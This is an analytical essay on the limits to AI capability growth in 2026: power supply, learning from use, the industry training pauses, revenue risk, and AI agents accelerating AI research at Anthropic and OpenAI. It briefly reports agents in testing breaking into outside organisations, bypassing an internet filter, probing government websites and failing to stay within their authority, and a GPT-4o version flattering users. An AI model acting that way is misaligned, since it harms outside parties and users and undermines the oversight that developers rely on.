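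Electricity constrains growth more slowly, but the constraint is harder to overcome by spending more. If a gigawatt of AI computing rents for about $12 billion a year, a rough rule of thumb, Anthropic's $40 billion pays for a little over three gigawatts. Two more years of fourfold annual growth at the same prices would raise that to more than 50 gigawatts, and the whole United States uses about 500 on average. More efficient chips would reduce the need, and some data centres would be abroad, but one company can't go from using less than a hundredth of a country's electricity to using a tenth of it in two years.

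Waiting for a grid connection can delay a data centre whose chips are ready. In June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates American power transmission, ordered all six grid operators under its authority to justify or reform their rules for connecting large users, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026). Anthropic has promised to pay for the grid upgrades its data centres need and to bring new power generation online. Those promises may ease the opposition new data centres face in many places, but power lines still take years to build.

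### What developers learn from use

Suppose an agent books a supplier's invoice to the wrong account and a clerk corrects it. The developer can turn the correction into a practice task, with a copy of the invoice, a mock accounting system and a program that checks which account the agent chose. The next model can attempt the task thousands of times in training. The developer can also improve the agent without changing the model, for example by giving it a tool to look up how the firm booked the supplier's earlier invoices.

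Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its autocomplete model on users' reactions. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025) gives an example in which an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25, and showing nothing scores zero. A suggestion with a chance p of acceptance has an expected score of 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25, so the model learns to show nothing when that chance is below 25 per cent. Cursor released new versions several times a day and used the reactions to each one to train the next. The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), and users gained mainly from fewer interruptions.

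Training on users' reactions can also make a model worse. In April 2025 OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training a new version of GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people and endorsed bad ideas, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI concluded that its changes had weakened the training signal that had kept flattery in check.

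Autocomplete suits this kind of learning because the user judges each suggestion immediately, whereas an error in an insurance decision may come to light months later or never. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that reliability in consequential work comes only from gradual deployment. A developer puts the system into use where mistakes do little harm, learns from its failures, improves it and moves on to somewhat riskier work. Second Thoughts adds that each advance therefore has to wait until people have widely deployed the previous one. Societies also limit experiments on people, such as drug trials, no matter how capable the AI that designs them.

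Developers can simulate practice for agents instead of waiting for wider use to provide it. They can copy office software, fill it with invented customers and awkward cases, and run a million attempts without harming anyone. Agents' pass rate on the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index rose about sixfold in less than eight months, even though few clients were handing such projects to agents. In software, simulated practice has made models much more capable.

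Simulated practice is weaker on rare failures. Waymo's driverless cars once honked at one another in the middle of the night in the parking lot where they waited between trips, a problem few engineers would have thought to simulate. The number of cases needed to measure rare errors also supports Narayanan and Kapoor's position. To be 95 per cent confident that an agent makes a serious error in fewer than one case in 10,000, a firm needs about 30,000 cases in a row without one. A simulator can produce that many overnight, but the result applies only to the kinds of cases someone thought to include. An insurer that settles 200 claims a day would need 150 working days, and more if an error turned up. Simulation is therefore probably enough where mistakes are visible and reversible, while the pace of improvement depends on real use where mistakes are rare, serious and slow to surface.

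Privacy terms prevent developers from training on much of the most useful data, such as records of an agent failing to reconcile a bank's accounts. By default, OpenAI and Anthropic don't train on what business customers send them. Anthropic changed its consumer terms in 2025 and asked people on its personal plans, including those who use Claude Code, whether it could train on their conversations. If they agree, it keeps the data for up to five years.

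Developers also risk losing customers over how they handle data. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, lists data retention issues with Anthropic's Fable models among the reasons the company's growth slowed in the third quarter. Firms can still use their own records to write better instructions and tools for their agents, but those gains stay within the firm and don't advance frontier AI capability.

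Nobody has measured how much of the growth in AI capability comes from wider use, but the effect looks modest compared with that of money. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users before Claude Code existed, yet Anthropic took an early lead in coding agents. Even if a quarter of software progress came from users' records, a tenfold increase in effective compute would take only about 13 months without those records, instead of 11.

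### The pauses of 2026

Incidents can slow capability growth directly, because developers may stop training while they repair their safeguards. Anthropic raised the idea before it had a public incident of its own. In June 2026 the company argued that the world would benefit from being able to slow work on the most advanced models or halt it for a time, as Buntz (2026), in *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development*, reported. After agents in testing had broken into outside organisations, both companies halted some of their work:

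| Announced in 2026 | Company | What it halted | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks |
| 18 August | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| 31 August | Anthropic | Training in higher-risk simulated environments, and outside tests of hacking ability | Several weeks |
| By 25 September | OpenAI | All other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | Until it is confident in additional safeguards |
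| 28 September (press report) | OpenAI | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No date given |

The August entries come from the companies' own posts, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Press reports disagree about what led to the September halt. The Press Trust of India traced it to an agent that bypassed an internet filter during training, while the Associated Press tied it to agents that probed American government websites. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authority in internal tests. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic's prospectus says the company delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns.

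The August pauses were too short to matter much. If a tenfold increase takes 11 months, two weeks without training would extend that to about 11 and a half. If only one company stops, the frontier may not slow at all, since the company with the best model sets it. The September halt could matter more because OpenAI set a condition for restarting rather than a date. But OpenAI's researchers could still use agents during the halt, and their median daily use was still rising in October. The halt also didn't stop every launch, as the company released GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model for high-volume work such as processing invoices, in October.

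Going into December 2026, neither company has promised to slow down on its own for long. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as a commitment to admit outside evaluators but to slow its work only if the whole industry does. Once suppliers deliver, Anthropic's five largest computing contracts will cost it about $2 billion a week, and it will owe most of that whether or not the chips are running. Anthropic could use some of the chips to serve customers during a pause in training, but it would still have a strong financial reason to keep the pause short.

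### If adoption stalled

Some customers are already showing restraint. Buntz reports that Uber apparently used up a year's AI budget in four months and now caps spending at $1,500 per employee a month. Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* (2026) reports that Meta and Microsoft, both large customers of Anthropic, have been pushing staff towards in-house tools. Big Technology's *Anthropic’s IPO and Our Collective Leap Of Faith* (2026) quotes the head of the software company SAP as saying that firms don't always need the best model. If customers switch to cheaper models, agent use could keep spreading while the revenue that pays for frontier research stops growing.

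Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic's computing bills are fixed while its customers can leave at any time, which would make a stall in revenue growth painful. If its revenue run rate stuck at $81 billion from January 2027, it would have $66 billion left after sales, marketing and partners' fees, which take about 19 per cent. The five largest computing contracts come to $103 billion a year, so Anthropic would be $37 billion short before it paid any staff.

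The company could cover that gap for six years, or fewer with salaries and other suppliers included. It had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and raised another $107 billion in November, counting a private sale of shares. It could also give up its computing from SpaceX's AI unit, which costs about $37 billion a year at full delivery. Either side can end that contract on 90 days' notice from early 2027. The company must make its minimum payments to Google and Amazon regardless of how much computing it uses.

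The effect on capability would therefore come late, and in stages:

| Time since revenue stopped growing | What would probably happen |
|---|---|
| First 3 months | Run rates flatten, and Anthropic's quarterly results show it |
| 3 to 6 months | Developers drop short-term computing, or move chips meant for new customers to research |
| 12 to 18 months | The last computing booked before the stall arrives, and developers order little more |
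| 18 to 30 months | New models come from training runs no larger than the previous ones, and progress visibly slows |

Research could speed up in the second stage, because customer demand would no longer compete for chips. A cancelled contract would instead bring the slowdown forward by about a year. Computing prices would probably fall, so the same budget would buy more. Once research computing stopped growing, software progress alone would take about 27 months to increase effective compute tenfold, compared with 11 months before. That assumes software keeps improving at the same rate without more computing for experiments, which might require AI to take over enough of the research to compensate.

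OpenAI's revenue run rate was flat in October and November, and its quarterly performance was nearly 20 per cent below its own projections, but two months is too short a pause to count as a stall. Anthropic added $10 billion to its run rate in October alone, so some customers may have changed supplier. A forecaster should add the two companies' revenue together before concluding that demand has stopped growing, and then watch how much new computing they order. Orders are the better early sign for capability, because a drop in orders shows up more than a year before it affects the models.

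## Estimating the effect of AI agents on AI research

Revenue from customers takes a year or more to contribute to a new model, because developers order computing capacity long before they use it. Agents inside an AI laboratory can help with the next model immediately by writing training code, running experiments and working out why a run failed. If they speed up that work, capability could grow faster while most firms are still deciding whether to adopt agents. This use could therefore affect capability growth more than all the others combined.

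### Why laboratories can go first

An AI laboratory has few of the obstacles that slow agents elsewhere. Much of its work is code and experiments that a computer can score, and OpenAI's employees already get nearly all their output tokens from Codex. *Four views of AI automation*, an online essay, adds that a laboratory knows its own bottlenecks and can train models to relieve them. A laboratory can also record its researchers' work and train models to do it.

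An agent that finds a cheaper way to train models improves its successor, which may then find the next improvement sooner. This feedback doesn't occur when an agent files invoices, which only makes a firm's accounting cheaper.

*AI is now building AI* (Raj, 2026) reports that in August 2026 about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. If they never stopped, they would work as many hours as 126,000 people working 40 hours a week, though at any moment many are presumably waiting or redoing failed work.

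### The feedback condition

Research tends to get harder as people use up the easy ideas. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* describes two opposing effects: this growing difficulty slows progress, while AI that improves itself speeds it up. The result depends on the return to research, which is how many times software efficiency doubles when total research to date doubles. Software efficiency is how much a laboratory gets out of a given amount of computing.

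Suppose agents do all the research at a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips, and software twice as efficient lets those chips do twice as much research. Suppose also that doubling the total research done so far takes 12 months. With a return of 1.5, that doubling makes software 2.8 times as efficient (2^1.5). The next doubling needs twice as much research, but the agents now work 2.8 times as fast, so it takes 8.5 months (12 × 2 ÷ 2.8). With a return of 0.5, software becomes only 1.4 times as efficient, and the next doubling takes 17 months.

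| | Return of 1.5: length | Software efficiency at the end | Return of 0.5: length | Software efficiency at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 12 months | 2.8 | 12 months | 1.4 |
| Round 2 | 8.5 months | 8 | 17 months | 2 |
| Round 3 | 6 months | 23 | 24 months | 2.8 |

If the return is above 1, each round is shorter than the last and progress accelerates. If it is below 1, each round is longer than the last and progress slows, even though the agents are still improving. If it is exactly 1, every round takes 12 months.

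The example leaves out experiments. A new training method that looks good on paper may fail when tested, and testing it takes chips. Suppose running experiments takes half of all research time and can't be sped up. After the first round, agents that work 2.8 times as fast shorten only the other half, so a piece of research takes 68 per cent of its old time (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 2.8). Even with a return of 1.5, the second round then takes 16 months and the third 27, so progress slows instead of accelerating.

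Software improvements that reduce the computing needed to train a model can also reduce the amount needed to test ideas on one. If experiments sped up by the full gain in efficiency, the computing limit would disappear, but how much they speed up is a major unknown in the field. Whitfill and Wu tried in 2025 to measure how well extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computing for experiments, but their findings were inconclusive.

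### A first estimate of the loop's strength

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Cunningham, Althoff and seven other economists (2026), is the most explicit attempt to quantify this loop. Some people use "recursive self-improvement" for any case of AI helping to improve AI, and others only for AI that designs its successor without people. The economists instead ask when AI progress would speed up without any growth in staff or computing from outside, which they call self-sustaining acceleration.

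They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. Their condition multiplies three quantities, and the product has to exceed 1:

return to research × extra research effort per index point × index points gained from more efficient software

They put the return to research at about 1, because estimates from recent years suggest that software efficiency and research effort have each grown about threefold a year. They estimate from the past relation between computing and scores that one more index point takes roughly 15 per cent more software efficiency, which at a return of 1 requires about 15 per cent more research effort. A model that scores one point higher therefore has to make its laboratory's research at least 15 per cent more productive, or the next point will take longer to reach.

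When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, nobody had shown that AI made engineers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more. By spring 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think that estimate is very likely too high, but even a fourfold gain over 16 points is only about 9 per cent per point. The product of the three quantities is about 0.6, and they conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining.

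In the same model, a loop of 0.6 would still eventually make software progress 2.5 times as fast as growth in staff and computing alone would make it (1 ÷ (1 − 0.6)). A laboratory could therefore speed up substantially even if its progress could not sustain itself.

The conclusion is sensitive to the inputs, though. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that software efficiency grows tenfold a year. If research effort still tripled, this would lower the threshold from 15 to about 7 per cent, below the 9 per cent gain. Another estimate, of 2.5-fold growth a year, raises the threshold to about 18 per cent. The 9 per cent is also too high, because it treats a gain for engineers as a gain for research as a whole. If labour accounts for a third of research costs, as an earlier estimate for training models suggests, a fourfold gain in labour raises total research effort only about 1.6-fold,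 or 3 per cent per point.

Averages over 16 points can also hide a recent rise. In October, Anthropic's employees reported a 12-fold speed-up with its most capable internal model, double what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). At 15 per cent a point, a doubling corresponds to five points, so if the new model is less than five points ahead of Mythos 5, the self-reported gains would exceed the threshold for that step. But people overrate how much AI speeds them up, and the gap in points isn't public.

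In a note for METR (2026), two of the economists call their calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration, but they also describe ways in which one could start and then stop. If training a model has two stages that use equal amounts of computing, and agents can improve only one of them, then even eliminating that stage's computing would only halve the total, a single doubling of efficiency. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare agents to a robot that helps pick apples but reaches only the low ones. Early gains may be large because many easy improvements have accumulated, so extending them in a straight line will overestimate later gains.

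### What the laboratories report

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, rates the company's research and engineering work on a scale from 0 (no AI involved) to 5 (AI works alone). At level 3, Claude does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

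Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, according to its September post on the pace of AI development. The ratings draw on internal work records, including Slack, the company's chat service, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026). Nobody outside the company has published a check of the ratings. The step from level 3 to level 4 is a matter of degree, so if many tasks were close to the line in spring, a modest improvement could push them all across it within months. Still, a consistent upward bias would have inflated the February figure too, so the direction of change is more reliable than the level.

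The share of work that Claude leads also doesn't directly measure how much faster research goes. If Claude did its 26 per cent instantly and everything else went at its old pace, research would run 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). The true gain could be larger, because Claude helps with most of the rest, or smaller if some of the work is extra and nobody would have paid a person to do it.

That problem is worse for counts of code. Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code it merged in May 2026, and its *When AI builds itself* (2026) argues that delegating development to AI is already speeding it up. Lines of code merged per engineer per day at Anthropic rose about eightfold between 2024 and spring 2026. Outside Anthropic, Demirer and colleagues found that agents increased lines of code 17-fold but finished releases only 1.3-fold. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude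 writes 80% of its own code* (2026) reports that human review has become the constraint at Anthropic too.

Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher giving his own opinion, points out that if other work were a strict bottleneck, an engineer who used to spend half her time coding could at most double her code output, however fast coding became. An eightfold rise therefore means either that the other work has also become faster or that engineers now produce a lot of code they once wouldn't have bothered to write. Some of this extra code is useful, such as additional tests, but it adds much less to research than eight times as much of the old kind of code would.

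OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set the priorities. By OpenAI's own measurements, agents in October completed 35 per cent of four-to-eight-hour tasks without human help, and tasks of several days are presumably harder. The claim is plausible if it means that a researcher who steps in occasionally can get several days' work out of an agent, but misleading if it means that the agent can be left alone for that long.

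Outside tests have mostly found that agents are weak in judgement rather than engineering. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Repeating one case with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same outcome. Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, and researchers who have spent months on a question may be hard to please. But they know what a good answer looks like, and a laboratory needs answers that would satisfy researchers like them.

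Anthropic's data from its own staff's work is more encouraging about models' judgement. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers in 64 per cent of comparisons of research decisions, up from 50 per cent for Claude models released in 2025. These decisions arise during a project and are narrower than choosing what to study, so the result doesn't contradict the two case studies. Cunningham and colleagues also note that, in the companies' safety documents, models outperform people who had 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem but often fail at complicated debugging.

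Researchers have proposed better measures. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn that standard tests may not reflect real automation and propose tracking other measures, including the share of a laboratory's research spending that goes to capital such as chips instead of wages. That share should rise if agents replace researchers' time. Epoch AI argues that the American government's list of job tasks, which economists normally use to study automation, is far too broad for AI research, which needs a more detailed list.

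### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Anthropic plans to strengthen protection against theft of its models and monitor its own development more closely once AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. In its August risk report, the company said it didn't believe its models had reached this point (Rodriguez, *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, 2026). In September, it still found no sustained doubling of its pace.

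METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's evidence in its May review of an earlier risk report. It concluded that a staff survey provided little information because of its small sample and its framing of the questions. It also objected that Anthropic's argument did not account for the possibility of research speeding up greatly before AI fully automated it.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports on a visit from 12 August to 29 October, during which METR researchers conducted about fifteen interviews and saw test scores for models that Anthropic had not released. They estimate that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95 per cent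 confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). With every developer's models included, the figure fell to 1.4. METR says the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, making later growth look faster than it was, or because Anthropic tunes its models less to the tests than other companies do. For a forecast of frontier capability, 1.4 is the more cautious choice because it doesn't rely on one company's history.

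METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training computing did not cause it. If that share is right, Anthropic's pace would be about 1.2 times the old one without AI's contribution, instead of 1.9 times. The guess is highly uncertain, and METR believes other factors probably contributed to the initial jump in late 2025.

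If training compute kept growing at its old pace, software must account for the whole acceleration. If half of earlier progress came from compute and half from software, software progress would have to become 2.8 times as fast to make total progress 1.9 times as fast (0.5 + 0.5 × 2.8 = 1.9). An acceleration that large is either very good evidence of the loop or a reason to suspect that the index exaggerates. METR cautions that the true change may be smaller, because the index covers tasks that are easy to verify and growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. It also notes that further automation could make the change larger.

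Even the lower figure changes forecasts considerably. On the earlier rough assumptions, effective compute grows tenfold in about 11 months. If capability grows 1.4 times as fast, the gain that would have taken those 11 months takes about eight, and at 1.9 times as fast it takes about six.

The public can't check much of this. Anthropic could remove confidential information from the report, and METR says the redactions removed most of the evidence it found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended this in a post quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details are commercially sensitive and would show competitors how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised Anthropic's own analysis. METR took no payment beyond free tokens and had no obvious reason to exaggerate, so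 its judgement deserves weight, but it comes from a small team interpreting data that METR says have several plausible readings.

The report and Anthropic's September finding can both be right. METR's data include models that finished training between July and October, and the estimate has risen as newer models were included, from at least 1.5 in the document for Claude Opus 5.5 to 1.7 for Haiku 5.5 and then 1.9. A year at a faster pace may also not count as "sustained", and a strict reading of the threshold requires AI to cause nearly all of a doubling. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has crossed the threshold.

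### Research first, or the whole economy first

Forecasters disagree about whether agents will raise AI capability more by automating AI research or by automating the wider economy. In Epoch AI's GATE model, investment buys computing, AI automates tasks in every industry, and the extra output funds more investment. Ege Erdil and others who worked at Epoch have argued that most of AI's effect will come through this broad automation. They reason that research is a small part of the economy and requires so many abilities that an AI able to do all of it could also do most other office work. On this view, agents would already be transforming ordinary firms by the time they could replace AI researchers.

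Tom Davidson, Daniel Eth and the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, give more weight to research. Chip plants and power lines take years to build, but a laboratory can run a better algorithm on its existing chips as soon as it finds one. *Four views of AI automation* supports them by arguing that economy-wide productivity affects AI progress only indirectly, by speeding up data centre construction, and that slow institutions hold it back.

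The best argument on the Epoch side is that AI research depends on experiments, which need computing power. By one estimate, about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into experiments and other training runs that did not directly produce a released model, and the rest went into final runs. If progress needs that much trial and error, a shortage of chips will soon limit agents that think faster, and laboratories can buy more chips only with revenue from the wider economy. Davidson and Eth can answer that efficient software lets a laboratory do more with the chips it has, and that research can speed up without full automation. At Anthropic, people still run the research, and agents mostly assist them.

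For now, METR's findings favour the view that agents advance AI capability more through research than through sales. Capability at one laboratory seems to have accelerated without faster growth in training computing, while perhaps 4 to 6 per cent of American firms use agents. But customers paid for some of this acceleration, and without their money the agents would have had far less computing to run on. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, and Anthropic spent about five times as much on computing for research and its own use in early 2026 as a year before.

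In Cunningham and colleagues' full model, acceleration becomes self-sustaining when the software loop and the economic loops add up to more than 1, so the two sides may be arguing over parts of one total. If the software loop contributes 0.6, the economic loops need to add only a little more than 0.4, though nobody has good estimates of their strength. The economic loops are slower, so an acceleration that depended on them would take years to build up.

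The two loops would also have different effects outside the laboratories. The economists distinguish narrow capability, which helps improve algorithms, from the broad capability that most work requires. Agents could get much better at code and mathematics problems with clear scoring, and keep improving their own training, while remaining poor at client work or legal judgement. The economists think this narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term. If the index rises faster, forecasters should therefore wait for results on tests like the Remote Labor Index before raising their forecasts for other sectors.

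The next two years may help settle the dispute. Anthropic's contracts imply that its research computing will roughly double in the year to autumn 2027, a slower rate of growth than before. If capability still grows at its 2026 pace, research automation is probably making up the difference. If capability growth slows along with computing growth, that would support Epoch's side.

### Forecasts of automated research

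Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in May 2026 that there was a 60 per cent chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and says it is making strong progress. Both companies have inside information, but they also benefit when people believe in fast progress. In a METR pilot study in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that effective compute would grow three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster, a person with a proven record of accurate forecasts, gave 8 per cent.

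A few forecasts are old enough to compare with what happened:

| Forecast | Result so far |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, autumn 2025: a research intern by September 2026 | On time, by OpenAI's own measurements |
| Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher: AI speeds up progress 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026 | Probably too low, since METR's figures are 1.4 for all developers and 1.9 for Anthropic |
| Experts and superforecasters, 2025: 20 and 8 per cent chance of a threefold speed-up by 2029 | Undecided, though three is the top of METR's range for Anthropic |
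| Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, 2026: tens of thousands of AI workers at each laboratory within a year or two | Anthropic had about 30,000 agents running in August |

On balance, these results suggest faster progress than people expected. Mowshowitz had expected it, but he notes that even METR's own team had not foreseen a substantial acceleration. He also estimates that Anthropic is several months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. The evidence is still limited. OpenAI itself judged whether it met its target, the number of agents is a poor measure of their output, and the finding that Greenblatt's forecast was wrong depends on an estimate whose most important evidence is secret.

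Mowshowitz also says that a naive extrapolation puts AI that fully automates its own improvement less than a year away. Fitting a logistic curve to adoption illustrates this kind of extrapolation. If Claude led 1 per cent of Anthropic's research work in February and 26 per cent in August, and the ceiling is 100 per cent, the curve's speed is about 7 a year, compared with 0.5 for AI use among American firms. Claude would lead half the work by late October 2026 and 90 per cent by about February 2027.

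The extrapolation rests on two readings, which can't show where the trend will level off. People may keep choosing what to study and deciding whether surprising results are real long after agents do the rest. Even if Claude led 90 per cent of the work, a person would still be supervising, because "leads" is one level below working alone. If Claude did that 90 per cent instantly and people did the other 10 per cent at their old pace, research could run at most ten times as fast. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress within 12 months, but it changed its mind about this several times during the visit and has little confidence in the answer.

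Sarma and colleagues propose that governments revise their plans if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. In August, Anthropic's share was above 90 per cent if "substantially automated" means level 3, and 26 per cent if it means level 4. Level 4 is the better trigger, because at level 3 a person still directs the work closely, which limits the pace of research to what that person can keep up with. Anthropic says it will publish the index regularly, so the next readings will test the extrapolation. A level 4 share well below 50 per cent at the end of 2026 would mean that the steep summer rise had begun to level off.
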